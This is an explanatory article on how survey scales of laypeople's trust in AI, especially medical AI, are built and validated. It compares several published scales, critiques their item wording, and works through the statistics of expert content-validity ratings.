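# Building and Validating a Survey Scale of Laypeople's Trust in AI

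## What a trust scale measures and how one is built

A trust scale is a questionnaire made up of statements that people rate, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers combine the ratings into a score that represents an attitude nobody can observe directly. In psychometrics, the field that builds and tests such questionnaires, each statement is called an item and the attitude is called the construct. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, date the wide use of scales for trust between people to the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers later applied the idea to machines and then to AI. Scales written for laypeople, meaning people with no professional knowledge of AI, are recent.

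Two surveys about medical AI show what goes wrong without a shared scale. Wewetzer, Goetz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,790 residents of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein for *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens*. About 1,400 of them filled in the long version of the questionnaire, which had a single six-point question on trust in a diagnosis by AI. The mean answer was 3.53, compared with 1.96 for a physician's diagnosis. Lower numbers seem to mean more trust, because the text describes city dwellers (mean 3.38) as more trusting than country dwellers (3.63), but a note under the results labels the scale in the opposite direction.

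Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. They wrote their own six trust questions and tested them on 100 patients before the main survey. Among the patients, 43.6% reported "much" or "very much" trust in AI to provide accurate information about a diagnosis.

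We can't tell from these numbers whether people in Schleswig-Holstein trust medical AI more than hospital patients worldwide do. Converting both answers to a common range would not help much, because one question is about a diagnosis that AI makes and the other is about information that AI supplies. Any gap between the results could come from the people or from the questions. If both teams had used the same tested items, they could at least have ruled out the questions as the cause.

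### Why an attitude needs several items

The usual starting point is the classical model of test scores:

X = T + E

X is the score a person gets, T is their true score (the average they would get over infinitely many independent repetitions) and E is the error on this occasion. Suppose a woman's true score on a seven-point scale is 5. The first item contains the word "reliable", which reminds her of her car, and she answers 6. If that were the only item, her score would be off by one point. If she answers three more items with 4, 5 and 6, the errors on the four items are +1, −1, 0 and +1. Her mean score is then 5.25, which is off by only a quarter of a point.

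She was a little lucky, but averaging more items does generally reduce error. If the errors of the items are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error of the mean of k items has standard deviation σ/√k. With σ = 1, this is 0.5 for four items and 0.25 for sixteen. Halving the error takes four times as many items, so lengthening a scale soon adds too little precision to justify the respondent's extra time.

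The weakest assumption here is that the errors in the four answers are independent. If the respondent had read a news story that morning about an AI that found a tumour, the story could have raised all four answers together, and averaging would not have removed that error. Averaging does reduce the error peculiar to each item. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (2018), a primer for health and social research, gives this as the reason for using several items.

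Using several items also lets researchers estimate how much of the score is noise, based on how well the answers agree. They can't separate T from E using a single answer. Still, Kohn and colleagues point out that one item taken from a longer one-dimensional scale often predicts outcomes as well as the whole scale, and that a short question can be repeated many times during a task. But most of the single questions they found in use did not come from an established scale.

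### Trust and its neighbours

Two definitions of trust dominate the field. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", based on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reproduces this definition in full. Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) report in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that this second definition is the most common in research on trust in AI.

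The first definition emphasizes willingness and the second emphasizes expectation. Under both, trust arises only when a person is unsure of the outcome and could lose something by it.

The model of Mayer and colleagues has six components, and only one of them is trust. Three of the others regularly turn up under its name:

| Concept | What it is | Example: an app that checks moles | Usual way to capture it |
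|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | A person's estimate of the system's qualities | "This app recognises melanoma accurately." | Questionnaire |
| Trust propensity | A general readiness to trust, before meeting the system | "I usually trust new technology." | Questionnaire before any contact |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake | "I would let this app decide whether I see a doctor." | Questionnaire |
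| Reliance | Behaviour | The user skips the appointment because the app reports no danger. | Observation |

Mayer and colleagues divided perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles). Lee and See adapted these for machines as performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Perceived trustworthiness can differ from actual trustworthiness, since users can doubt an accurate app or admire an inaccurate one.

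*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users of a skin cancer AI, separated most of these by measuring them at different times. Participants reported their propensity to trust before they learned about the system, then first rated their trust in it after reading a description. During the task, they rated trust and trustworthiness separately and estimated the AI's accuracy, and these estimates could be compared with its real performance.

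Many questionnaires do not separate trust from judgments of quality. The eight trust statements in *Empowering breast cancer clients through AI chatbots* include "I trust AI to provide accurate and up-to-date information about breast cancer", which expresses trust, and "AI can be a reliable tool for emotional support in healthcare", which is an opinion about quality. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, doubt that the two can or even should be cleanly separated, because judging a system capable is a large part of what people mean by trusting it. But the two do not correlate perfectly, and a combined score cannot show whether people think a system is good and still refuse to depend on it.

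The distinction between attitude and behaviour is clearer. Everett and colleagues report cases in which people express trust in an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, as when a busy operator accepts a machine's output because there is no time to check it. So trust scales and records of use cannot replace each other.

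Some philosophers object to measuring trust in AI, arguing that trust requires a partner with motives and that machines can only be reliable. A scale can leave that dispute open because it measures how people regard the system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

### What changes when the respondents are laypeople

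Much of the older research studied operators, such as pilots and plant controllers, who supervise one machine and see its failures. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) gives examples of questions from earlier scales that suit few other settings. One is whether the robot acts as part of the team. Another is, "How many mistakes do you think you will make over 200 trials?" These questions don't fit a patient using a phone app, who has no team and isn't completing a series of trials.

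An item works only if respondents have the information to answer it, a requirement listed in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*. Laypeople often lack that information about AI. Of the hospital patients Busch and colleagues surveyed, 13.4% had never heard of AI, another 58.6% knew little about it (for example, from a television documentary), and only 1.5% described themselves as experts. Most such people can say whether a system's method seems sound to them but can't judge whether it is, so the items have to ask for their impression in words they all understand.

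Laypeople have often never used the system either, so they rate a description or a video. Their general propensity to trust has the most influence before they have any experience with the system, and according to Kohn and colleagues, that influence fades as experience accumulates. A score from a first encounter may therefore reflect the respondent more than the product. Respondents also only imagine the vulnerability in both definitions, because someone watching a video about cancer screening is not risking a missed cancer.

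### How researchers usually measure trust in AI

Kohn and colleagues searched the literature on trust in automation up to June 2020. They found that researchers most often measured trust with questions they had written themselves, more often than with any one published scale or any one behavioural or physiological method. Often these researchers asked only one question, along the lines of "To what degree do you trust this system?" Kohn and colleagues suspected that some researchers did not know about the existing measures and that others found them unsuitable.

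Newer reviews suggest that the habit continues. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire, and another that more than half change the validated questionnaire they start from, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers then check whether the changed version still works. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of studies with robots, found that 26.5% of the articles used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools.

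Medical surveys published in 2026 show the same variety. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people which diagnostic arrangement they would trust most, and 62.8% picked a doctor working from expertise alone. This ranks the options but doesn't measure how much anyone trusts AI. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, a survey of prostate cancer patients, used ratings from 0 to 10 and justified combining the AI ratings by their high internal consistency (an alpha of 0.92). An alpha that high means the answers rise and fall together, which would also happen if every item measured enthusiasm for technology instead of trust.

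A published scale has not necessarily been well tested. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) criticizes existing scales because their developers did not consistently use adequate samples, use separate samples for development and validation, or check that the scale works the same way in different groups. The most popular one, the Jian scale, was made in 2000 to measure trust in automation. Researchers did not test it thoroughly with AI until about 25 years later, when Scharowski and colleagues did so, followed by McGrath, Lack and colleagues in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

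### The Larasati scale and its six stages

Larasati and colleagues, at the Open University in Britain, looked for a validated scale of non-experts' trust in AI, found none and built one. It concerns AI that assesses a person's risk of cancer or other illness, including apps that people can use without a doctor. The scale has 16 items, each rated from 1 to 7, with two for each of eight dimensions: understandability, technical competence, reliability, helpfulness, personal attachment, user autonomy, faith and institutional credibility. The team treats these dimensions as factors that influence trust and measures trust through them, so several are close to perceived trustworthiness. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, later built a scale for people who take health advice from AI, because they judged that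 earlier instruments covered only trust in generic technology and perceived trustworthiness.

The work on the Larasati scale went through six stages, each of which guards against a different error.

1. Item development, from the literature and from laypeople's own accounts, guards against a set of items that omits part of trust or brings in something else.
2. Item evaluation, by experts and then in interviews with laypeople, catches items that are irrelevant or that respondents understand differently from their authors.
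3. Survey administration, with enough suitable respondents, keeps the later statistics from resting on chance, careless answers or the wrong population.
4. The test of dimensionality shows whether the items group as the authors assumed, since otherwise a score may add up unlike things.
5. The test of reliability reveals scores that consist largely of random error.
6. The test of validity looks for scores that are consistent but reflect something other than the intended construct.

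The order matters because the later tests use only the items that survived the earlier stages. Statistics computed on sixteen items cannot show that a seventeenth, for example on privacy, is missing. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* divides the work into nine steps. The Larasati sequence omits two of them: dropping weak items based on survey answers, and exploring how many factors those answers contain. Instead, the authors used experts' ratings to decide which items to keep, and they set the eight dimensions beforehand.

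A scale that passes the sixth stage has been validated for a particular interpretation and use of its scores, although the stage's name may suggest that it is valid for any later use. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidelines from three American professional associations, define validity as the extent to which "evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores" that a proposed use requires. The same 16 ratings might support the claim that British adults trust one version of a screening app more than another, but fail to support a prediction about who will follow the app's advice.

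Larasati and colleagues conclude that their scale is valid for measuring and comparing non-experts' trust in AI medical support systems. In their discussion, they suggest that it might also work for AI systems in general, but they caution that earlier research found trust in technology and trust in medical technology to be different constructs, even though they share attributes. Using the scale for a chatbot or a self-driving car would require new evidence that it is valid for that use.

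## Defining trust and writing the items

Before writing any items, researchers need a definition of trust precise enough to determine what belongs in the scale. For example, items on curiosity, enjoyment and support for AI research fit if researchers define trust as a positive attitude towards AI, but not if they define it as willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake.

Kopka and colleagues defined trust narrowly for TAIGHA, their scale of trust in AI health advice. Trust is the "willingness to follow health advice from an AI" because one expects it to help. Distrust is a "protective stance" of avoiding the advice because one expects it to do harm. Each has a cognitive part (the expected effect on health) and an affective part (feelings such as reassurance or unease). McAllister drew this cognitive-affective distinction in 1995 for trust between people in organisations.

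The next step is to look for an existing scale that fits, since reusing one saves work and makes scores comparable. Larasati and colleagues found two serious candidates. Madsen and Gregor (2000) built a scale of trust in computers with five items for each of five dimensions: reliability, technical competence, understanding, confidence and personal attachment. Its items correlated strongly with one another, but its scores related poorly to outside criteria. McKnight and colleagues (2011) built a scale of trust in a specific technology, and its scores related better to those criteria. Larasati and colleagues judged that such general scales would need changes for laypeople and medical AI, so they wrote their own. They still drew heavily on Madsen and Gregor's scale, and all five of its dimensions have a close counterpart in the new one.

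### Where the eight dimensions came from

Researchers can identify the dimensions of trust deductively, by starting from theory, or inductively, by starting from what laypeople say. Larasati and colleagues used both methods.

For the deductive part, they read research on trust in automation, computers, robots, information systems and other people, and merged factors that different fields had described in different words into six dimensions.

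| Dimension | Meaning | Origin | What the published items describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | The system performs its tasks accurately | Literature | The system |
| Reliability | It works consistently | Literature | The system |
| Helpfulness | It gives adequate, effective and responsive help | Literature | The system |
| Understandability | The user can predict what it will do | Literature | The respondent's own understanding |
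| Personal attachment | It suits the user's taste | Literature | Liking |
| Faith | The user is confident in it even in untried situations | Literature | Siding with the system when unsure |
| User autonomy | Users can make their own decisions | Focus group | Control over the system's features |
| Institutional credibility | Overseeing bodies have tested or certified it | Focus group | Confidence because of the maker and regulation |

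Theories of trust between people include benevolence, the belief that the other party wants to do good. Larasati and colleagues reasoned that technology has no intentions and replaced benevolence with helpfulness. That merger changed the meaning, because an app can be helpful and still serve its advertisers first, and the scale has no item about whose interests the system serves. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, which introduced the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS), kept a dimension called Benevolence and Integrity. One of its items is about whether AI would knowingly hurt the respondent's organisation, which only makes sense to people who think AI can know things.

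For the inductive part, Larasati and colleagues wrote a vignette (a short fictional story) about an AI that anyone could use to get an early cancer diagnosis. They based it on the experiences of breast cancer survivors and made it dramatic to provoke opposing views. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They aimed for 40 members of the public and 40 healthcare workers but got 53 people in total. Participants read the story and wrote down the main problems and benefits they saw in such systems. Wrong or inaccurate diagnoses came up 34 times and fast results 18 times. Trust came up 13 times, always as a worry that people would trust the AI too much or too little.

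The answers suggested no new dimension. This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because the participants wrote short answers about problems and benefits and were not asked what would make them trust the system.

The same 53 people rated the importance of 18 draft statements, three for each dimension, from 1 to 7. Seventeen had means above 5. The other, about feeling a sense of loss if the app became unavailable, had a mean of 3.0, but a version of it is still in the published scale. Larasati and colleagues also calculated how consistently people rated the three statements within each dimension and took the good results as a sign that the draft was a sound start. But someone can consider accuracy extremely important and still think the app is inaccurate, so consistent ratings of importance are little evidence of how the items will work when people rate a real system.

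Eight students and staff of the Open University read the vignette and discussed trust in person in a one-hour focus group. Several comments concerned certification. One participant suggested that the AI should spend two years in a residency with physicians, as a young doctor does. Others wanted to decide for themselves about treatment, how much information to receive and whether to use the AI at all. Based on this discussion, Larasati and colleagues added institutional credibility and user autonomy.

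They had left out institutional credibility because McKnight and colleagues treat trust in institutions as separate from trust in a specific technology. The focus group shows why inductive work is worthwhile, since reading more of the same theory would not have brought this dimension back. However, a quarter of the scale's dimensions now rest on one conversation among eight people at a university. For HAITS, the researchers held twelve interviews and two focus groups of four, stopping when they heard no new themes. Most of what they heard matched items they already had, and only nine of their 72 candidate items came from this work.

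Neither route gave Larasati and colleagues a dimension for risk, although vulnerability is central to the definition they started from. They mention the controversy over the NHS giving patient records to Google's DeepMind, yet no item is about privacy. A woman who thinks an app is accurate but expects it to leak her health data can't report that concern on the scale.

### Trust or the causes of trust

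Larasati and colleagues measure trust through factors that influence it, so it is not obvious what a total score means. Items can relate to a construct in two ways.

In a reflective model, the construct produces the answers:

xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ

Here T is the person's trust, xᵢ is the answer to item i, λᵢ is the strength of the link between T and xᵢ, and eᵢ is error. If trust rises, all the answers tend to rise. The items are like symptoms of one illness, so dropping one only makes the measurement somewhat less precise.

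In a formative model, the parts produce the construct:

T = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₈F₈ + u

F₁ to F₈ are the eight factors, each weight w is how much one factor contributes to trust, and u is everything else that affects trust. The factors don't necessarily rise together, and dropping one changes what the score measures. The weights are unknown until someone measures trust separately from the factors. A plain average gives all eight factors equal weight, so liking an app counts as much as thinking it accurate.

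The Larasati scale mixes the two models. Its two understandability items plausibly reflect one thing, the feeling of understanding the system, but understanding, competence and regulation look like ingredients of trust. Suppose a developer adds an explanation to a cancer app, and a user raises both understandability ratings from 4 to 6 while leaving the other fourteen unchanged. Her mean score rises by 4/16, or a quarter of a point. Her willingness to depend on the app may not have changed, or may even have fallen if she learned from the explanation how crude the method is.

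The total is therefore safer to read as a summary of how favourably someone sees the conditions for trust. The eight separate scores are more useful to a designer, who can act on a low rating for understandability but can't do much with a low total. A team that wants to measure trust itself should add several items on willingness to depend. The two faith items come closest to measuring this willingness, especially the one about believing "in the AI system rather than myself".

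Kopka and colleagues built TAIGHA around this objection. They avoided the model of Mayer and colleagues because its attributes mostly describe the party being trusted, and they wanted items about the respondent's own thoughts and feelings when deciding whether to follow advice.

They only partly succeeded. "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" fits their aim well. "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health" is still a judgement of the advice. "I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice" leaves each respondent to decide what trust is, which is the problem a definition should solve. Although the definition begins with willingness to follow advice, none of the five trust items is about whether the person would follow it.

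### What the items refer to

Each item has a referent, the survey researchers' term for what the item is about. TAIGHA has the narrowest referent, a single piece of advice that the respondent has just read. The Larasati items are about "the AI system", a health app that respondents see in a video. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), whose items are about large language models in general, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The HAITS items are about generative AI, a term the researchers explained to respondents.

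With a narrow referent, everyone rates the same thing, but the score does not generalize far. Kopka and colleagues, for example, state that TAIGHA does not measure trust in an AI tool as a whole. With a broad referent, respondents each think of their own example. If one person thinks of a chatbot that helped with a letter and another of a robot in a film, their scores may differ partly because they are rating different things.

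A broad referent also brings in people who have never used the technology. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, De Duro and colleagues found that the 479 who had never used a large language model averaged 7.42 on the six-item TILLMI, where the lowest possible total is 6, compared with 14.55 for the others. They interpreted this as lower trust, but several items assume use, such as "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts". People who have never written a prompt can only disagree, whether they distrust the technology or have had no reason to try it.

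The noun an item uses for the technology also matters. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested this in two online experiments with native English speakers, most of whom lived in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no other description. They rated the technology it named on six properties, including complexity, familiarity and how far humans can control it, and compared its ability with a human's on thirteen tasks, from recommending products to diagnosing mental illness.

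In their second experiment, Langer and colleagues had 622 people read a story in which a decision-maker either assigned a worker a machine part to check or evaluated the worker's performance from recorded customer calls. The stories came almost word for word from an earlier study by Lee, who had called the decision-maker an "algorithm". Langer and colleagues used six terms for it, plus a human manager for comparison, and asked how much people trusted it to do the job well.

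The terms changed the properties people perceived in the system and their evaluations of it, including trust. So if one team surveys patients about "algorithms" and another about "AI", the trust scores can differ even if the patients and the systems are the same. Terms often vary like this. Langer and colleagues mention a series of studies on medical AI that gave participants four different descriptions, including "a computer program" and "a well-trained algorithm".

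The effect is probably strongest when people know nothing about a system except its name, as in the first experiment. A video like the one Larasati and colleagues used gives respondents more information. The associations of "AI" have also surely changed since 2021, when most people had never used a chatbot like today's. It is therefore better not to correct old scores for the choice of word. It is best to pick a term that laypeople use, explain it once and keep it the same in every item and survey.

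### Writing and checking the wording

Researchers write more items than they need because experts, interviews and statistics will each remove some. They differ a lot in how many they write:

| Scale | Source of the first items | Candidates | Final items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larasati | Literature and focus group | 40 | 16 |
| HAITS | 63 from existing scales, 9 from interviews and focus groups | 72 | 22 |
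| TILLMI | Researchers, from theories of trust | 8 | 6 |
| TAIGHA | A language model, from a definition | 60 | 10 |

The HAITS researchers followed a rule of writing about three times as many items as they wanted to keep. Larasati and colleagues wrote five items for each dimension and kept two. De Duro and colleagues had only four for each of their two dimensions, so after dropping two items they could hardly drop any more.

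The most familiar rule of wording is that an item should contain only one judgement. An item with two is called double-barrelled. The first understandability item joins "I understand how the AI system works" to "I feel confident I will be able to use it in the future". These judgements can differ, since many people confidently use a satnav without knowing how it works. Someone who would rate the first half 2 and the second half 6 might answer 2, 4 or 6, and the researcher can't tell what the answer refers to. On a strict reading, at least eight of the 16 published items have this fault: both items for understandability, helpfulness, personal attachment and institutional credibility.

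One TILLMI item reads, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Agreeing with it is scored as trust, but the second half describes someone who keeps control. De Duro and colleagues suspected from the pattern of answers that people had responded only to the opening words, but the item is still in the final scale.

A second rule is that each item should add something new. The two helpfulness items break this rule because they are nearly the same. One is "The AI system provides me with the effective and responsive help I need," and the other is that the system responds "effectively and responsively" to the respondent's needs when they want help.

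The two items are almost the same sentence, so anyone who agrees with one will agree with the other, and the pair will look very consistent in later statistics. But a respondent who misunderstands "responsive" will get both wrong, so the errors in the two answers are not independent. In effect, the dimension has one item, and that item is double-barrelled. A better second item would cover another side of helpfulness, such as whether the result makes clear what the user should do next.

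Other rules are easier to show next to possible rewrites, which would need testing like any new item:

| Rule | Wording in the Larasati scale | Problem | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents must be able to answer | "responds the same way under the same conditions" | Nobody can see this in one short video | "I expect the AI system to give the same result if I repeat the check." |
| Leave out built-in reasons | Feeling assured "because it is made by a reputable institution" | Some people feel assured for another reason, or doubt the institution | "A reputable organisation made this AI system." |
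| Avoid absolute words | "always want to use it" | Even an enthusiast may disagree with "always" | "I would like to use this AI system again." |
| Use everyday words | "functionalities and features I can control" | It sounds like a software manual | "I can change how the AI system works for me." |

The last row also shows how items can fail to match the dimension they are meant to measure. The focus group wanted patients to make their own decisions, including about treatment, but both published autonomy items are about controlling the software's functions. A patient could have full control of an app's settings and still feel that its conclusion leaves her no choice.

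A writer can catch many of these faults by reading each item next to the definition of its dimension. Others show up only when laypeople explain in interviews what a word means to them.

### Negative items and answer options

All 16 Larasati items are worded positively, so agreement always means more trust. This makes the scale easy to answer but leaves it open to acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. Someone who ticks 6 for every item gets a mean of 6. If half of the items were negative and the researchers reversed those answers (8 minus the rating, on a seven-point scale), the same person would get 6 on one half and 2 on the other. The researchers could then see the contradiction, although the mean of 4 still wouldn't reflect the person's true attitude.

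However, people misread negative items, especially those containing "not". A tired respondent who overlooks the word gives the opposite of the answer they intended. Negative items may also form a separate factor merely because of their wording.

Another reason some researchers include negative items is that they regard distrust as a separate attitude. In HAITS, items such as "The AI is deceptive" make up a dimension called Perceived Risk. TAIGHA has five trust and five distrust items. Kopka and colleagues called trust and distrust orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, in the TAIGHA preprint of December 2025, but called them related in the version published in July 2026. The change was sensible, since both versions report a correlation of −0.84 between the two factors.

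With a correlation that strong, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from attitudes and how much from wording. For example, one trust item is about feeling comfortable following the advice, and one distrust item is about feeling uncomfortable following it. The distrust item "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks" better supports a separate dimension, because a person can expect an app to be useful and still see a danger in it. A few negative items are worth including in a scale for laypeople, provided they have content of their own and don't just add a "not" to a positive item.

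The last choice is the set of answer options. Larasati and colleagues used seven degrees of agreement, while TAIGHA and TILLMI have five. With two items per dimension, seven options allow 13 different mean scores and five allow nine, so short dimensions benefit somewhat from the longer format. Another approach is to fit the options to the question, as in one that Langer and colleagues adopted, whose answers run from "do not trust at all" to "extremely trust". This removes the bias from respondents' tendency to agree with statements, but each type of question needs its own labels.

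Adding more response options does not help if everyone agrees with the items. The means of the five TAIGHA trust items lay between 3.55 and 3.78 out of 5, with the answers bunched towards the top, and Kopka and colleagues warn that the scale may not separate high levels of trust well. Harder items would help more, such as "I would follow this advice without asking anyone else," which only very trusting people would agree with.

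### Items written by a language model

Kopka and colleagues did not write the TAIGHA items themselves. They used AI-GENIE, a method in which a language model writes candidate items and software then filters them before any person has answered one. It worked in these steps:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, their definitions of trust and distrust and of the cognitive and affective parts. The model wrote 60 items.
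2. A second model turned each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Items with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The software grouped the items by these numbers and compared the groups with the intended ones.
4. It removed items that were too similar to others.
5. It repeated the grouping many times on resampled data and removed items that kept changing groups. At the start, some items landed in the same group only 5% of the time. Among the 28 that remained, the lowest figure was 81%, and the groups matched the intended structure perfectly.

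Ten experts from medicine, human-computer interaction, psychology and computer science rated the relevance of the 28 items. Kopka and colleagues dropped eight items that fewer than eight experts had found relevant. To be strict, they also dropped ten that exactly eight experts had found relevant. This left ten items, five for trust and five for distrust. Next, 30 laypeople rated whether the items were clear. All 30 found eight of the ten items clear, and 28 found the least clear item clear.

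For the main test, Kopka and colleagues analysed the answers of 385 people in the UK. Each read one of 27 realistic descriptions of a health problem and chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. The questionnaire answers fitted the intended structure of two related factors, and answers to the items within each factor were very consistent (alpha 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust).

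The second choice made it possible to compare trust scores with behaviour. For 146 people, the AI's advice differed from their first choice, so they could switch to it. Their TAIGHA scores correlated with switching at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the older Jian scale. Kopka and colleagues think this is because their items are about trust and the older ones are about trustworthiness. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence intervals, 0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39, overlap a great deal. The TAIGHA items also mention the advice that people had just accepted or rejected, which could explain a stronger link whether the items measure trust or trustworthiness.

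The method saves labour. It quickly produced a large pool of items and removed duplicates and stray items, with no need to pay respondents. Kopka and colleagues also cite research in which model-written items were often better than human ones, and 30 laypeople had little trouble with the items from their own study. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may well write better items.

Even so, the experts' ratings led to the removal of 18 of the 28 items that had passed every automatic filter. The filters rely on how similar the texts are. Sentences about comfort have different embeddings from sentences about discomfort, so the software puts them in different groups. This grouping reflects the English wording, and only people's answers can show whether they hold two separate attitudes.

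The model also worked from the researchers' definition, so if that definition had omitted something important to patients, the 60 items would very likely have omitted it too. This step had no equivalent of the focus group in which people brought up certification and autonomy. The cuts also left four distrust items that name a feeling (uncomfortable, distressed, tense, uneasy) and only one about expected harm, although the definition gives both parts equal standing. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that the close agreement among their items comes with limited breadth.

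A language model can also stand in for survey respondents. De Duro and colleagues had GPT-4 answer their eight draft items 800 times before they surveyed any people. The simulated answers looked good enough to go ahead, and many of them resembled the human answers that followed, but those on the item about having the last word did not. GPT-4 seems to have taken the whole sentence into account, while people seem to have stopped at the first clause. The simulation could not have revealed this fault, which appears only when a reader is in a hurry, and a more capable model would presumably read the sentence even more carefully.

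## Having experts rate the items

Researchers who have spent months on a set of items tend to read them the way they meant them. So before respondents see the questionnaire, they show it to outside experts, who assess content validity, the degree to which the items represent the whole construct and nothing else. The experts can judge whether each item is relevant to its dimension, whether the items together cover the construct, and whether the wording is clear.

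*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* warns of two problems with a scale's content. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons that have little to do with the construct, such as some respondents liking an app's colours. Later statistical analysis often reveals this, because an item about colours will correlate weakly with items about accuracy. The second is construct underrepresentation, where the scale leaves out an important part of the construct, which later analysis cannot restore. The Larasati scale, for example, leaves out privacy.

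A scale's statistics can even look better when it omits part of what it should measure. Suppose four items about an app's accuracy all correlate with one another at 0.6, and two items about privacy correlate with each other at 0.6 but with the accuracy items at only 0.2. Alpha, the usual estimate of internal consistency, is then 0.79 for all six items and 0.86 for the four accuracy items alone. A team that never thought of privacy would report the higher figure. Beck and Gable (2001), in *Ensuring Content Validity*, warn that elegant statistics cannot substitute for validity.

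### The panel and the form

Panel members should know the subject or how to develop scales, and they should have had no part in writing the items. Panels usually have five to seven members. Larasati and colleagues recruited seven people from their own research network: two scale developers from psychology, two people from computing, one AI expert and two medical experts. The mix makes sense, since a doctor may notice that an item misrepresents diagnosis and a psychologist may notice that it combines two questions. But none is described as a specialist in trust, and people who know the researchers may rate the items too generously.

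Each expert took part in a one-hour interview and filled in a form. For each dimension, the form contained the definition, a question about whether the expert understood it, and five candidate items, making 40 items in all. The experts used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with two statements about each item: that it "fully represents the definition" of its dimension, and that it is clear, consistent, specific and understandable to a non-expert. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as agreement.

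The word "fully" is a poor choice because a good item usually covers one part of a definition and other items cover the rest. An expert who takes the question literally has to mark such an item down, so items that cover the whole definition do best. This may help explain why so many of the published items are double-barrelled, including the two nearly identical helpfulness items, one approved by seven experts and the other by six. It would be better to ask whether the item is relevant to the definition.

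The form, as the paper describes it, also had no question about what was missing. An expert who approved every item but thought a trust scale for medical AI should also cover privacy could say so only in the interview. Larasati and colleagues used the interview comments to refine the dimensions and reword items, but they don't report which comment led to which change. Reporting this would have been useful, because a low rating shows that an expert objects to an item but doesn't explain why, as a comment does.

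### Turning votes into an index

The usual summary of the ratings is the content validity index (CVI). If A of N experts rate an item as relevant, then

CVI = A/N

*Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) compared the CVI with alternatives and largely defended it, because it is easy to compute and understand and it focuses on whether experts agree that an item is relevant. Its weakness is that some agreement could arise by chance. The paper's remedy was to convert the CVI into a modified kappa. The first step is to calculate the probability that exactly A of N experts would approve an item if each of them tossed a coin:

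Pc = [N!/(A!(N−A)!)] × 0.5^N

The second step is to remove this chance agreement:

kappa = (CVI − Pc)/(1 − Pc)

If six of the seven experts approve an item, its CVI is 6/7, or 0.857. There are seven ways to choose the one expert who disagrees, and seven experts rating at random could produce 128 equally likely sets of ratings, so Pc is 7/128, or 0.055. Kappa is therefore (0.857 − 0.055)/(1 − 0.055) = 0.849. If only four experts approve, the CVI is 0.571. There are 35 ways to choose the four, so Pc is 35/128, or 0.273, and kappa is 0.410.

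These are all the values that occurred in the running case:

| Experts agreeing, of 7 | CVI | Pc | Kappa | Number of items, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.055 | 0.849 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.164 | 0.658 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.410 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.273 | 0.214 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.164 | 0.146 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 3 |

With a fixed panel, an item's CVI and kappa both depend only on how many experts approved it, and both fall as approvals fall. The two indices therefore put the items in the same order, and reporting both for the same seven experts adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

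The correction helps when panels differ in size. Three approvals from four experts and six from eight both give a CVI of 0.75, but kappa is 0.67 for the smaller panel and 0.72 for the larger. However, the correction makes no difference when every expert approves an item. Kappa is then always 1, even on a panel of two, where experts deciding by coin flip would both approve the item one time in four.

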